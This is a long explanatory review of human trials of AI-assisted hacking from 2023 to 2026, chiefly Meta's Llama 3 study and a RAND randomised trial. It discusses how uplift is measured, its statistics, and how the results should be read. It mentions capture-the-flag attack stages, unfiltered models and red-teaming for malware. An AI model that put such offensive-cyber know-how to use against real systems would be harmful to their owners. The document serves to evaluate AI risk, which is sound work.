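# Human trials of AI-assisted hacking, 2023 to 2026: what they tested and what they found

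## What a hacking uplift study measures

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than comparable people, or the same people, do without it. This difference is called the uplift. Researchers have run such studies in biology, medicine, law and software engineering. In cybersecurity, the task is usually to attack a computer system or piece of software that the researchers have prepared.

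Governments and AI developers use the results of uplift studies to judge whether a model would let more people carry out cyberattacks, or let existing attackers do more. Google, for example, has promised to track whether its models assist with high-impact attacks (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). A model's score on a test of hacking knowledge is not enough to judge this, because a person still has to get useful help out of the model and act on it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these studies, call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI access does not improve performance.

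### The exercise and the stages of an attack

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to break into real companies, so most use capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which participants hack a deliberately vulnerable target. Teachers and recruiters used CTFs long before anyone tested AI with them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a 2026 study of novices, describes CTFs as hard for beginners to get into.

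*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual competition format. Every team receives the same set of puzzles, which may include program files, recordings of network traffic or a website that exists only for the event. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in each puzzle. A player who finds the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points, and harder puzzles earn more. Difficulty varies enormously between events, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows the level of the competition. Competitions for school pupils such as picoCTF rely on well-known weaknesses that take a few steps to exploit, university events such as CSAW are harder, and DEF CON's contest is for experts.

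Other exercises give the player a whole machine to take over. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, used two machines of this kind at Meta and divided the attack into four stages, each with its own test of completion:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker finds the target on the network and can name the services it runs.
- **Finding a weakness:** the attacker identifies a flaw, or a password left where outsiders can read it, that offers a way in.
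- **Exploitation:** the attacker uses that weakness and can now run commands on the machine as an ordinary user.
- **Privilege escalation:** the attacker moves from an ordinary account to "root", the account with full control.

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each of four steps completes the whole attack only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

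### Two ways of stating uplift

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people attempt an attack without AI and 20 succeed, while another 100 attempt it with AI and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, the difference between the two success rates. The same result can be expressed as a ratio: AI made people 1.5 times as successful, or raised the success rate by 50%.

The same relative increase can produce very different absolute gains, depending on the starting success rate. Going from 2% to 3% and going from 60% to 90% both multiply the rate by 1.5, but the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds thirty.

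Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure. It has no unit, so researchers can compute it for success rates, speed or quality scores. If nobody succeeds without AI, the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite value as a warning that the model has given people an ability they previously lacked, and they want such cases to receive the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable if many AI users succeed, but one lucky success among a hundred AI users, against none in the other group, would also produce an infinite ratio, even though the difference would be only 1 percentage point. It is safest to find both groups' success rates and calculate the ratio and the difference from them.

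The hacking studies report uplift in different ways, so their headline percentages are not comparable. Wan and colleagues give the relative change in the number of stages completed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by the research institute RAND, gives the percentage-point change in completed attacks.

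### Choices that shape the result

**Who takes part.** Criminals and spies, the people of most interest, do not volunteer for experiments, so researchers recruit students, professionals or security specialists instead. Novices are better suited to testing whether AI widens the pool of attackers, and experts to testing whether it makes capable attackers more dangerous. In Meta's study, a "novice" was anyone without professional hacking experience, practice in the relevant kind of CTF or a hacking certificate. But every participant already knew how to use a Linux terminal, a window for typing commands, so many members of the public would not have qualified.

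Uplift depends on participants' experience with AI as well as their experience with hacking. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. Some researchers train participants beforehand or recruit people who already use the tools, which makes the experiment more representative of practised attackers and less representative of first-time users.

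**What the comparison group may use.** Comparing AI users with people who have no outside help measures the AI's total contribution, but it overstates the AI's practical benefit because real attackers look things up. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want the people without AI to have web search, documentation and other ordinary tools. A third option is to give the comparison group an older AI model. This suits a developer deciding whether to release a new model when attackers can already use the old one, and it will normally show a smaller uplift than a comparison with web search. Web search is becoming a less stable baseline as AI spreads into everyday software.

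Researchers must also keep the comparison group away from the AI. This is harder than keeping untreated patients in a drug trial away from the drug, which they can rarely obtain, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If some people in the comparison group use one, the measured uplift shrinks. Paskov and colleagues collected remedies that include restricting laptops, blocking websites and letting participants admit to cheating after the session without penalty, so that researchers can drop their data.

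**Chatbot or agent.** With a chatbot, a person has to act on the advice. Meta's participants copied text by hand between the chat window and the terminal, and decided which suggestions to try. An agent runs commands and reads their results itself. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) distinguishes work that a person steers with AI assistance from work that an agent carries out with minimal intervention. Agent studies come closer to how an attacker might use current tools, but they reveal less about what people do with advice, and the person's own skill can affect the result less.

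Researchers also have to choose the model's safety settings, because commercial models sometimes refuse requests for help with hacking. Wan and colleagues used an unmoderated version of their model, which is the right choice for measuring what the model could contribute in the worst case. A model with its usual safeguards gives a better estimate of the help an ordinary customer would get. Safeguards can also change during an experiment, so participants in the first and last weeks of a long study may in effect use different tools. A researcher on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model began to refuse more often after an unannounced update.

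A study can test a whole attack or a single step. A whole attack is closer to the event that worries governments, but testing it can miss real help from AI. Suppose AI raises the share of people who get through the first stage from 50% to 80%, but only 5% of those who get through can finish the rest. Completed attacks then rise from 2.5% to 4%, a difference that a study of ordinary size would be unlikely to detect. Such help is easier to detect with a single-step task. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, tested one activity, working out what a program does without having its source code. But better performance on one step need not produce more successful attacks. With either kind of task, a study that finds no uplift on one route into a system has not tested the other routes.

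**What counts as success.** Completion is the clearest and least disputable outcome. Partial progress, such as the number of stages reached, uses more of the data and can show an improvement even when hardly anyone finishes, but it counts early and late stages equally unless the researchers weight them. Time matters because a faster attacker can try more targets. But only people who finish have a finishing time, and AI may change who finishes. If it helps some slower participants finish, the AI group's average time can get worse even though the AI helped everybody.

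### How much each design can show

A randomised controlled trial offers the strongest evidence that the AI caused a difference. Researchers decide at random who gets the AI, so the two groups should be similar on average in skill, patience and experience, as well as in traits that nobody measured. Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were trials of this type. The median number of participants across all 16 was 110. Even in a randomised trial, participants know whether they have an AI, and their expectations of it can change how hard they try.

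The next design compares the same people with and without AI, which removes differences in ability and makes better use of a small number of volunteers. Its weakness is that the order of the tasks can affect the results. Meta's participants always worked without the AI first, so they may have carried over what they learned in that first hour. Meta randomised only which of the two machines they attacked first. Basque and colleagues randomised both which of two programs each participant analysed with AI and the order of the programs. Their experiment is therefore also randomised, and close to a trial with separate groups.

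Comparisons of self-selected teams are considerably weaker. *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a report by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compares teams that entered a competition with and without AI agents. The numbers are large, but teams that choose to bring agents may differ from the rest in skill, preparation or determination, and adding more teams would not remove that difference.

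A study that only observes people using AI, with no comparison group working without it, cannot measure uplift. Tang and colleagues, for example, gave 41 competitors an AI assistant and recorded how they used it. These records can show how people ask for help and where they go wrong, but not how well the same competitors would have done without the assistant.

Tests of a model alone do not measure uplift. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran an AI agent on the challenges from the RAND trial with only minimal human oversight. This tests what the system can do, which may matter a great deal for security, but largely leaves out the person. The same gap exists in biology, where Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a human study because rising benchmark scores had left it unclear whether novices with a model outperform novices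 with the internet. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce dangerous output, has a similar limit because it usually stops once the output appears, before anyone has tried to use it.

A model-only test is informative when people are also tested alone and with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring all three conditions and dividing the joint result by the higher of the other two. In the invented experiment, people succeeded 20% of the time alone and 30% with AI. If the model alone succeeded 60% of the time, the uplift would still be 1.5, but the second ratio would be 30 divided by 60, or 0.5, because people with AI succeeded only half as often as the model alone.

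The table lists the main studies from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Study | Year | Design | Sample | Comparison | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND) | 2026 | Randomised trial | 157 people | Control groups without AI | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots |
| Basque and colleagues | 2026 | Same people with and without AI, assigned by chance | 48 people | A second program, analysed without AI features | AI features inside a code-analysis tool |
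| Wan and colleagues (Meta) | 2024 | Same people, AI always second | 62 people | Web search | Llama 3 405B, as a chatbot |
| Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift* | 2026 | With and without AI, some people in both settings | 38 people, 101 task attempts | Internet only | Code written by mid-2025 models |
| Hack The Box | 2026 | Self-selected teams | 120 AI teams, 958 human-only teams | Human-only teams in the same competition | AI agents with human oversight |
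| Tang and colleagues | 2026 | Observation | 41 people | No AI-free group | A chat assistant offering several models |
| Sperisen and colleagues (RAND) | 2026 | Model alone | No participants | Participants in the earlier RAND trial | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |

### Significance and confidence intervals

Even in a perfectly designed study, two groups will rarely score the same, because one will happen to include more skilled people or have a better day. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In the invented experiment, with 100 people in each group, an AI that made no difference would still yield a gap of 10 points or more, in either direction, about one time in ten. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, so this one is not. With 400 people in each group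 and the same success rates, luck would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand experiments, so the result would be significant.

With a 5% significance threshold, a researcher who makes twenty separate comparisons to test a useless AI should expect about one to pass by chance. Basque and colleagues use this threshold and correct their results when they make several comparisons.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the smaller version of the invented experiment, the standard calculation takes the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 / 100) + (0.3 × 0.7 / 100), which is about 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed 10 points, from about −2 to +22 points. The AI may have slightly harmed performance, had no effect, or doubled the number of successes.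 With 400 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect.

Che and colleagues got both a significant and a non-significant result from one experiment. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71, which excludes zero, so the result is significant, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also combined the results task by task, using a measure of how likely a person with the code is to outperform a person without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72. That includes 0.5, so the result is not significant, which they attribute to having only eight tasks to combine.

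## Meta's 2024 study of novices and experts using Llama 3

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 language models, for the public to download. A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Wan and colleagues assessed eight kinds of security risk for the release, mostly with automated tests. They ran an experiment with 62 Meta employees to find out whether the model could bring beginners at hacking up to the level of an attacker, and whether it could make skilled attackers faster.

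Wan and colleagues had little earlier research to build on. They cite one demonstration in which researchers used ChatGPT to carry out a single test break-in, and a Microsoft report that real attackers might already be using language models. Neither compared how a group of people performed with and without AI.

### Participants and procedure

Meta advertised the study in employee interest groups, some focused on security and some not. Of the 141 people who volunteered, 97 were eligible, meaning they were full-time employees, knew how to use a Linux terminal and worked in a country where Meta had approved the research. Of those 97, 85 got a place in a session and 62 finished. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of the other 23 failed to turn up and how many gave up partway. If some left because they were stuck, the people who remained were more able or more patient than the group Meta had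 scheduled. This would bias the results less than in a trial with separate groups, because the study compares each person with themselves.

Meta sorted volunteers into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their self-reported hacking experience, without telling them which group they were in. A technical job alone did not make someone an expert, so the novices may have included engineers who knew a good deal about computer security.

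The study consisted of 12 sessions over two weeks, with novices and experts attending separately. Participants worked individually, with supervisors helping over a video call. After a short introduction, they spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine but no language model. Five to ten minutes later, they spent an hour attacking a second machine using both the search engine and Llama 3. They then filled in a survey.

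Both targets came from Hack The Box, whose users mostly rated them in the three easiest of ten difficulty levels:

- **Wifinetic** has a file server that holds a backup containing a password. The password also opens an ordinary user's account, and from there the attacker has to crack a wireless passphrase to become root.
- **Antique** resembles a network printer. One of its services gives away an encoded password. The attacker decodes it, logs in and then abuses the printing software to read files that belong to root.

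Participants received the target's network address but not its name, which made it harder to look up a published solution.

The chatbot had no safety filter and no connection to the target, and Meta did not tell participants which model it was. Wan and colleagues write in the main text that they encouraged people to use it, but in the appendix that they gave no guidance on how much to use it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having the chatbot available, regardless of how much each person used it. In one exchange, a participant asked about weaknesses in a type of HP printer and about a particular network port. The reply listed default passwords and flaws in SNMP, the network-management service that exposed the password on Antique.

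Participants recorded when they completed each of the four phases: reconnaissance, finding a weakness, exploitation and privilege escalation. The study lead then checked their claims against a transcript of every command they had typed, corrected the times and removed phases they had not completed. The check was necessary because the loose instructions let participants mark the second phase complete once they had "an idea of where to go next", while the study lead counted it only if they had found the actual password or flaw.

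One grading rule may have made the AI look less helpful than it was. Participants got credit for reconnaissance only if they found the relevant services with a network scanner. Some people tried SNMP tools on Antique without scanning for the service first, and this did not count. A participant whom the chatbot pointed straight to the right service could therefore have saved time but received no credit for reconnaissance.

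### Results

The table lists the measured results. The p-values come from significance tests, for which Wan and colleagues used the usual 5% threshold.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed without Llama 3 | 32 | Not reported |
| Phases completed with Llama 3 | 39 | Not reported |
| Change in phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
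| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 22% increase among novices amounts to seven more completed phases. The 31 novices had four phases each, or 124 in total. They completed 26% of these without Llama 3 and 31% with it, a difference of about 6 percentage points. The average per novice rose from 1.03 phases to 1.26, or one extra phase for every four or five people.

No novice completed the fourth phase in either hour, with or without AI. The phase was too hard to show a difference, which is called a floor effect. Without that phase, 93 remain, and the novices' success rate rises from 34% to 42%. The machines were easy by Hack The Box's standards, but an hour was too short for these participants to take one over.

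Wan and colleagues do not give the number of phases that experts completed. The 31 experts could complete at most 124, so a fall of 6% is no more than eight phases.

The time savings are hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues calculated them only from people who reached the same checkpoint in both hours. This excludes novices who completed a phase only with the AI, who matter most for judging whether AI creates new attackers. The figures also compare a phase on one machine with the equivalent phase on another. And the phases that novices completed faster with the AI would not have taken them much longer without it.

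Novices' results in the second phase, finding a weakness, differed substantially between the two hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the model did help at this point, that would fit the comments of one experienced participant, who found it good at weighing up next steps and poor at identifying specific exploits. It would also fit a separate test in which Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 405B attack a Windows machine by itself. The model found services on the network efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

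### What participants thought of the chatbot

Novices were more positive about the chatbot than experts were. One expert joked that "the AI is as bad as I am" at these machines. Each number below is out of 31.

| Survey answer | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned faster or more efficiently with the model | 22 | 17 |
| The model helped "quite a bit" or "a lot" in reaching goals | 16 | 12 |
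| Suggestions were relevant at least about half the time | 22 | 19 |
| The model reduced mental effort | 22 | 13 |
| The model increased mental effort | 2 | 6 |

On the survey question about relevance, Wan and colleagues report figures of 65% for novices and 42% for experts in their text, but the counts in their table work out to 71% and 61%. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant benefit in the survey was that novices reported less mental effort.

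Twenty-two novices felt that they had learned faster, but the group completed only seven more phases in the second hour than in the first. If nobody did worse in the second hour, at most seven novices got further. The others may have learned something without finishing another phase, but the study did not test what anyone had learned. Lower mental effort might also help an attacker keep working for longer over several weeks, but a one-hour exercise cannot show this.

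The survey is still a poor guide to who benefited, because people who felt helped were barely more likely to have sped up. Wan and colleagues compared each person's answers with the time they had saved, using a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The coefficient was 0.04 for how much people said the model had helped them reach their goals, 0.13 for mental effort and 0.19 for the relevance of its suggestions.

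Expectations may have raised the ratings. *A Chat Assistant for Software Exploration in a 3D Software Visualization* (2026), a study of eleven people, warns that participants may have assumed the assistant was better than working by hand. Meta's volunteers did not know which model they were using, but they worked for a company that builds such models and may well have guessed.

### The AI always came second

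Meta randomised the order of the machines, so any difference in difficulty between Wifinetic and Antique should largely cancel out. But everyone worked without AI first and then with it, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed between the two hours.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of tools for finding faults in AI systems, also used a fixed order. Its limitations section explains that practice and fatigue push in opposite directions and that a study of this kind cannot separate them. In Meta's study there were several such influences:

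| Influence on the hour with AI | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants had learned techniques in the first hour | Too high |
| They already knew the equipment and had just been hacking | Too high |
| They were tired | Too low |
| Some sessions overran, and participants had meetings to get to | Too low |
| At least one person waited for full replies so that observers could see them | Too low |

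Wan and colleagues acknowledge all of these except tiredness. Waiting for replies is a side effect of being observed, and would have happened in any order. The reply about the HP printer took 37 seconds to appear, so waiting for twenty replies that slow would take more than 12 minutes of the hour.

Meta's experiment measures the effect of the AI plus the effect of working in the second hour, which together came to about 0.23 phases per person for novices. The results don't show how much came from each. If practice made the second hour better by 0.2 phases, the AI contributed almost nothing. If tiredness and time pressure made it worse by 0.2 phases, the AI contributed 0.43, nearly twice the measured figure.

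The order of the two hours could even explain why novices improved and experts did not. Novices had more to learn from an hour's practice, while experts already knew the techniques and could still get tired. A useless chatbot would then appear to help novices and slightly hinder experts, just as a chatbot that really helped novices and distracted experts would. The expert result is even harder to interpret because a model outage stopped one session between the two hours, so seven of the 31 experts did the second hour on a later day, when they were rested and had had time to think.

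Meta could have reduced the problem by giving half the participants the AI first. For those people, the difference between working with and without AI would be *a* − *s*, and averaging that with the other half's *a* + *s* gives *a*, the effect of the AI alone. This works only if the second hour has the same effect in both orders. Someone who starts with a chatbot may remember what it taught them and do better in the hour without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

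A separate control group avoids this carry-over but requires more participants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on Llama 3, describes an experiment that used separate groups to test whether the models would help people plan chemical or biological attacks. Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan, either with the internet alone or with the internet and Llama 3. Experts scored the plans, and this experiment also found no significant uplift. Meta ran a preliminary study to check that the sample would be large enough. The hacking study had fewer participants than Wan and colleagues wanted because they were short of supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts.

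### Whether the significance test fits the data

Wan and colleagues calculated their p-values with a log-rank test, which medical researchers use to compare how long two groups of patients survive. In this study, "surviving" means not yet having completed a phase. Suppose 20 people with AI and 20 without are still working on a phase after ten minutes, and then one of them completes it. If the AI makes no difference, that person is equally likely to be from either group. The test repeats this calculation at every completion and adds up the differences between the actual and expected results. It accounts for speed as well as success, and it can include people who run out of time.

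The standard test assumes that every observation is independent of the others. In Meta's study the same people appear on both sides, and each of them can contribute several phases, which creates two errors:

- **The same people worked with and without AI.** A skilled person tends to do well in both hours. The standard test treats differences in skill as random noise, even though the design was meant to remove them. This makes it too cautious, so it can miss a real effect.
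- **One person can complete several phases in an hour.** Someone having a good hour may complete two or three, and the test counts them as separate pieces of evidence. This makes it too ready to find an effect.

The published figures do not show which error is larger, so the true p-value for novices could be above or below 0.34.

Wan and colleagues combine all four phases in their main graph, but they do not say whether they did so in the test. If they did, there is a further difficulty, because people who get further attempt more of the difficult phases, and their failures there pull the average down. Every novice started the first phase, and each completed phase led to an attempt at the next, so the 31 novices started 31 + 32 = 63 phases without AI and 31 + 39 = 70 with it. They completed 51% of the phases they started without AI and 56% with it. That is an improvement of only about 10%,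 less than half of the 22% increase in completed phases. Comparing the AI and non-AI results within each phase before combining them would avoid this problem.

A simpler analysis would count how many more or fewer phases each novice completed in the second hour. The published totals are compatible with very different answers:

- **Seven novices completed one more phase and the other 24 stayed the same.** If the second hour made no difference, each change would be as likely to go down as up. All seven would then go the same way only about 1.6% of the time, so the result would be statistically significant.
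- **Twelve novices completed one more phase, five completed one fewer and 14 stayed the same.** The total is still seven extra phases, but luck would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. The result would not be significant.

Determining which case is closer to the truth would require each person's pair of scores, but Wan and colleagues published only group totals, and their public release of test materials covers only the automated tests. Even a significant result would not prove that the AI caused the improvement, because practice in the first hour could also have caused it.

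### How far the results support Meta's conclusions

Wan and colleagues describe the result in some places more strongly than the evidence supports. They correctly report that Llama 3 gave no statistically significant uplift, but they also call the uplift "negligible" and any benefits to novices "marginal and inconsistent". To support these claims about the size of the effect, Meta would need a confidence interval that ruled out a useful benefit, and it reported none. With 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Wan and colleagues warn that it could detect only large ones.

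Their most defensible conclusion is in the appendix, where they write that the data cannot show whether the novices' improvement came from the AI, chance or some unmeasured bias. Shorter accounts omit this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "insignificant uplift" without the word "statistically", which readers could easily take to mean that the uplift was too small to matter. The technology news site VentureBeat treated the result as confirmation that models still need substantial human oversight, but the experiment could not confirm that because a person was in charge in both hours.

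The data support one fairly firm conclusion about novices, that Llama 3 405B did not enable most technically competent beginners to complete a simple attack quickly. None of the 31 novices took over an easy machine within an hour, even with an unfiltered model. If one in ten people like them could have done so, the chance of seeing no successes would have been only about 4%. This conclusion applies to a 2024 chatbot used for an hour. Sperisen and colleagues have since found that 2026 agents can do tasks that novices with 2025 chatbots could not.

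### Trials by other AI developers

Amazon's safety framework defines uplift studies as controlled trials with two groups. Meta's experiment roughly meets this definition, although the same people made up both groups. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) list uplift studies among their methods, but their cyberattack testing was red-teaming and did not measure uplift. They describe Amazon's security staff trying to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software, and they mention no comparison group or number of participants.

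Anthropic has entered its model Claude in hacking competitions against human teams. Claude came 30th of 161 teams in one event and solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a much harder event held in April 2025. These results compare an AI system with people, so they do not measure uplift either.

Developers have run human trials in other fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One was an Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Another, a later controlled trial, found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

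Such trials are rare partly because of their cost. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that large human studies are expensive and that practical constraints may lead organisations to use their own employees as participants, as Meta did. No other developer is known to have run a comparable hacking trial, although one could be described in the long safety reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft publish. Aguirre and colleagues, whose own trial was commissioned by a government institute, recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide.

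## The RAND trial with 157 participants

The nonprofit research institute RAND ran a randomised trial of AI-assisted hacking between September 2025 and January 2026, and published it on 28 May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department, commissioned the trial. Each person worked either with AI or without it, which avoided the order problem in Meta's study.

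Aguirre and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of attacker gain most from AI in general, whereas Meta had tested one model it was about to release. Companies had already reported the first real cases of misuse, but there was little evidence about people who weren't expert hackers, so RAND designed the trial around them.

### Design

RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. The published results compare two skill tiers, novices and technical participants. Sperisen and colleagues report that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. RAND's summary of the trial doesn't define either tier, so a RAND novice may have known more or less than a Meta novice, who had to be able to use a Linux terminal.

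The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises covering three areas:

- **Network operations:** finding machines and services on a network and getting from one to another.
- **Operating system exploitation:** abusing flaws or careless settings in the system that runs a computer.
- **Vulnerability discovery and exploitation:** finding a flaw in a piece of software and making use of it.

RAND built three end-to-end attack chains, one easier than the others, and divided each into a series of questions. Participants had eight hours, compared with one hour per machine in Meta's trial, so they were less likely to fail only because they ran out of time.

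The AI group used models from three companies, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were about a month old when the trial began, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 was about seven months old and noticeably weaker. RAND's main results combine all the models, so they may understate the benefit of the stronger ones.

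Several figures needed to judge the results are missing from the summary:

- the number of people in each tier
- the share of each group that completed each chain
- the confidence intervals
- the number of people whose times went into the speed comparison
- the number who dropped out, if any
- the resources that the control groups could use, apart from the fact that they had no AI.

It is unclear whether RAND compared the chatbot users with people who could search the web or with people who had no outside help.

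### Completed attacks

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

If the 18-point figure is accurate, AI access led to one extra success on the easiest chain for every five or six novices who had it. Among technical participants, it led to one extra success for every twenty.

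Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in completed chains as "generally statistically insignificant". "Generally" leaves room for an exception, but they do not mention one in the summary. A single exception would be weak evidence, because two tiers and three chains make six comparisons. If the AI had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time.

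An uplift of 18 points can be statistically non-significant when groups are this small. With only two tiers, RAND would have had four groups averaging about 39 people. As an illustration, if each group had 39 people, and 20% of novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to +38 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the success rate. RAND's real interval could be wider or narrower.

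It is even less certain that novices gained more than technical participants. The two uplifts differ by 13 points, but that difference is subject to the margins of error of both. If 50% of technical participants in the illustration succeeded without AI and 55% with it, the interval for the difference between the uplifts would run from about −17 to +43 points.

Without the baseline, the result also cannot be expressed as a ratio. An 18-point rise would make novices 4.6 times as successful if they started at 5%, but 1.4 times as successful if they started at 50%. A high baseline could also explain why technical participants gained less. If 90% of them completed the easiest chain without AI, their uplift could not have exceeded 10 points.

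RAND suggests that the larger estimate for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most and so narrows their gap with stronger ones, though it rightly calls its evidence on this point "limited". Results from hacking competitions are mixed. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), AI teams in Hack The Box's competition had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. But Tang and colleagues saw novices write poorer prompts than experienced players, which led to errors and failed tasks.

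The harder chains contribute almost nothing to the uplift estimate because both groups had hardly any successes. The results do show that 2025 chatbots did not make these attacks achievable for most people like RAND's participants, even with eight hours to work. This finding was soon out of date, as Sperisen and colleagues showed by giving the same challenges to 2026 agents.

### Onboarding and execution uplift

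Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, in which AI improves performance throughout the attack. They suggest that AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

These two kinds of uplift affect the number of completed attacks differently. Suppose a novice without AI has a 50% chance on each question they reach in a chain of four. One hypothetical AI raises the chance on the first question to 80% and leaves the others at 50%, while another raises the chance on every question to 60%.

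| Share of novices who get past | No AI | Help with the opening question only | Help with every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 25% | 40% | 36% |
| Question 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Question 4 | 6.3% | 10% | 13% |

The AI that helps only at the start looks better after one question, but it produces fewer completed attacks. Its advantage over no AI stays at 1.6 times throughout the chain. The advantage of the AI that helps everywhere grows from 1.2 times to about 2.1 times, because each improvement multiplies the ones before it. RAND could use this pattern to tell the two apart if enough people reached the later questions.

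A simpler approach is to look at each question separately and compare only the people who reached it. But this can make execution uplift disappear. Suppose each group contains 40 strong novices and 60 weak ones. Without AI, all the strong novices and none of the weak ones answer question 1. With AI, 30 of the weak ones answer it too. On question 2, the AI adds 10 percentage points to everybody's chance of success:

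- **Without AI**, 40 strong novices reach question 2 and half of them answer it, a success rate of 50%.
- **With AI**, 24 of the 40 strong novices answer it, and so do 6 of the 30 weak ones. That is 30 out of 70, a success rate of 43%.

The AI helped everyone on question 2, but the success rate fell because less skilled people were now attempting it. An analyst who looked only at these rates would conclude that the AI helped at the start and did slight harm afterwards. It is unclear from the summary whether RAND calculated uplift on later questions from everyone or only from people who reached them, so this effect could explain some of the apparent concentration of uplift at the start.

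RAND could avoid the problem by randomly choosing some participants from each group and giving them the answers to the opening questions, so that they start partway through. Any advantage the AI users among them still had would be execution uplift.

### Skill or motivation

Even if the uplift was concentrated at the start, RAND's explanation combines two effects of AI, teaching novices skills and keeping them from giving up. A novice who learns from an AI how to scan a network may keep that skill if they lose access to the model. Help with getting through a discouraging first hour may provide only encouragement, which someone who expects to make money from an attack might not need.

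A difference in motivation could also come from the control groups. Some people in them were probably disappointed not to get AI. If that made them give up sooner, the AI group would look more persistent even if the chatbot had encouraged nobody.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Activity records.** If motivation was the cause, AI users would have kept working for longer and made more attempts, with about the same success per attempt. If they had gained skill, a larger share of their attempts would have worked.
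- **A test without AI afterwards.** AI users who had learned something should do better than the control group on a fresh beginner's task. If they had only copied answers, they should not.
- **A control group with a stronger incentive.** RAND could pay some people without AI for each question they answer. If payment closed most of the gap on the early questions, motivation would be the likely cause.
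- **Chat transcripts.** Requests for explanations would suggest learning, while pasting in the question and copying out the reply would suggest that the model was doing the work.

A 2025 biology trial shows how useful transcripts can be. It found no substantial uplift among novices in the laboratory, and one explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that text cannot convey. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given participants incorrect advice. Missing know-how was therefore not the only obstacle, and a more accurate model might produce a different result.

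Asking participants whether they felt motivated would be less reliable. In Meta's study, people's opinions of the chatbot had almost no relationship to the time they saved with it.

### Why the speed figures can mislead

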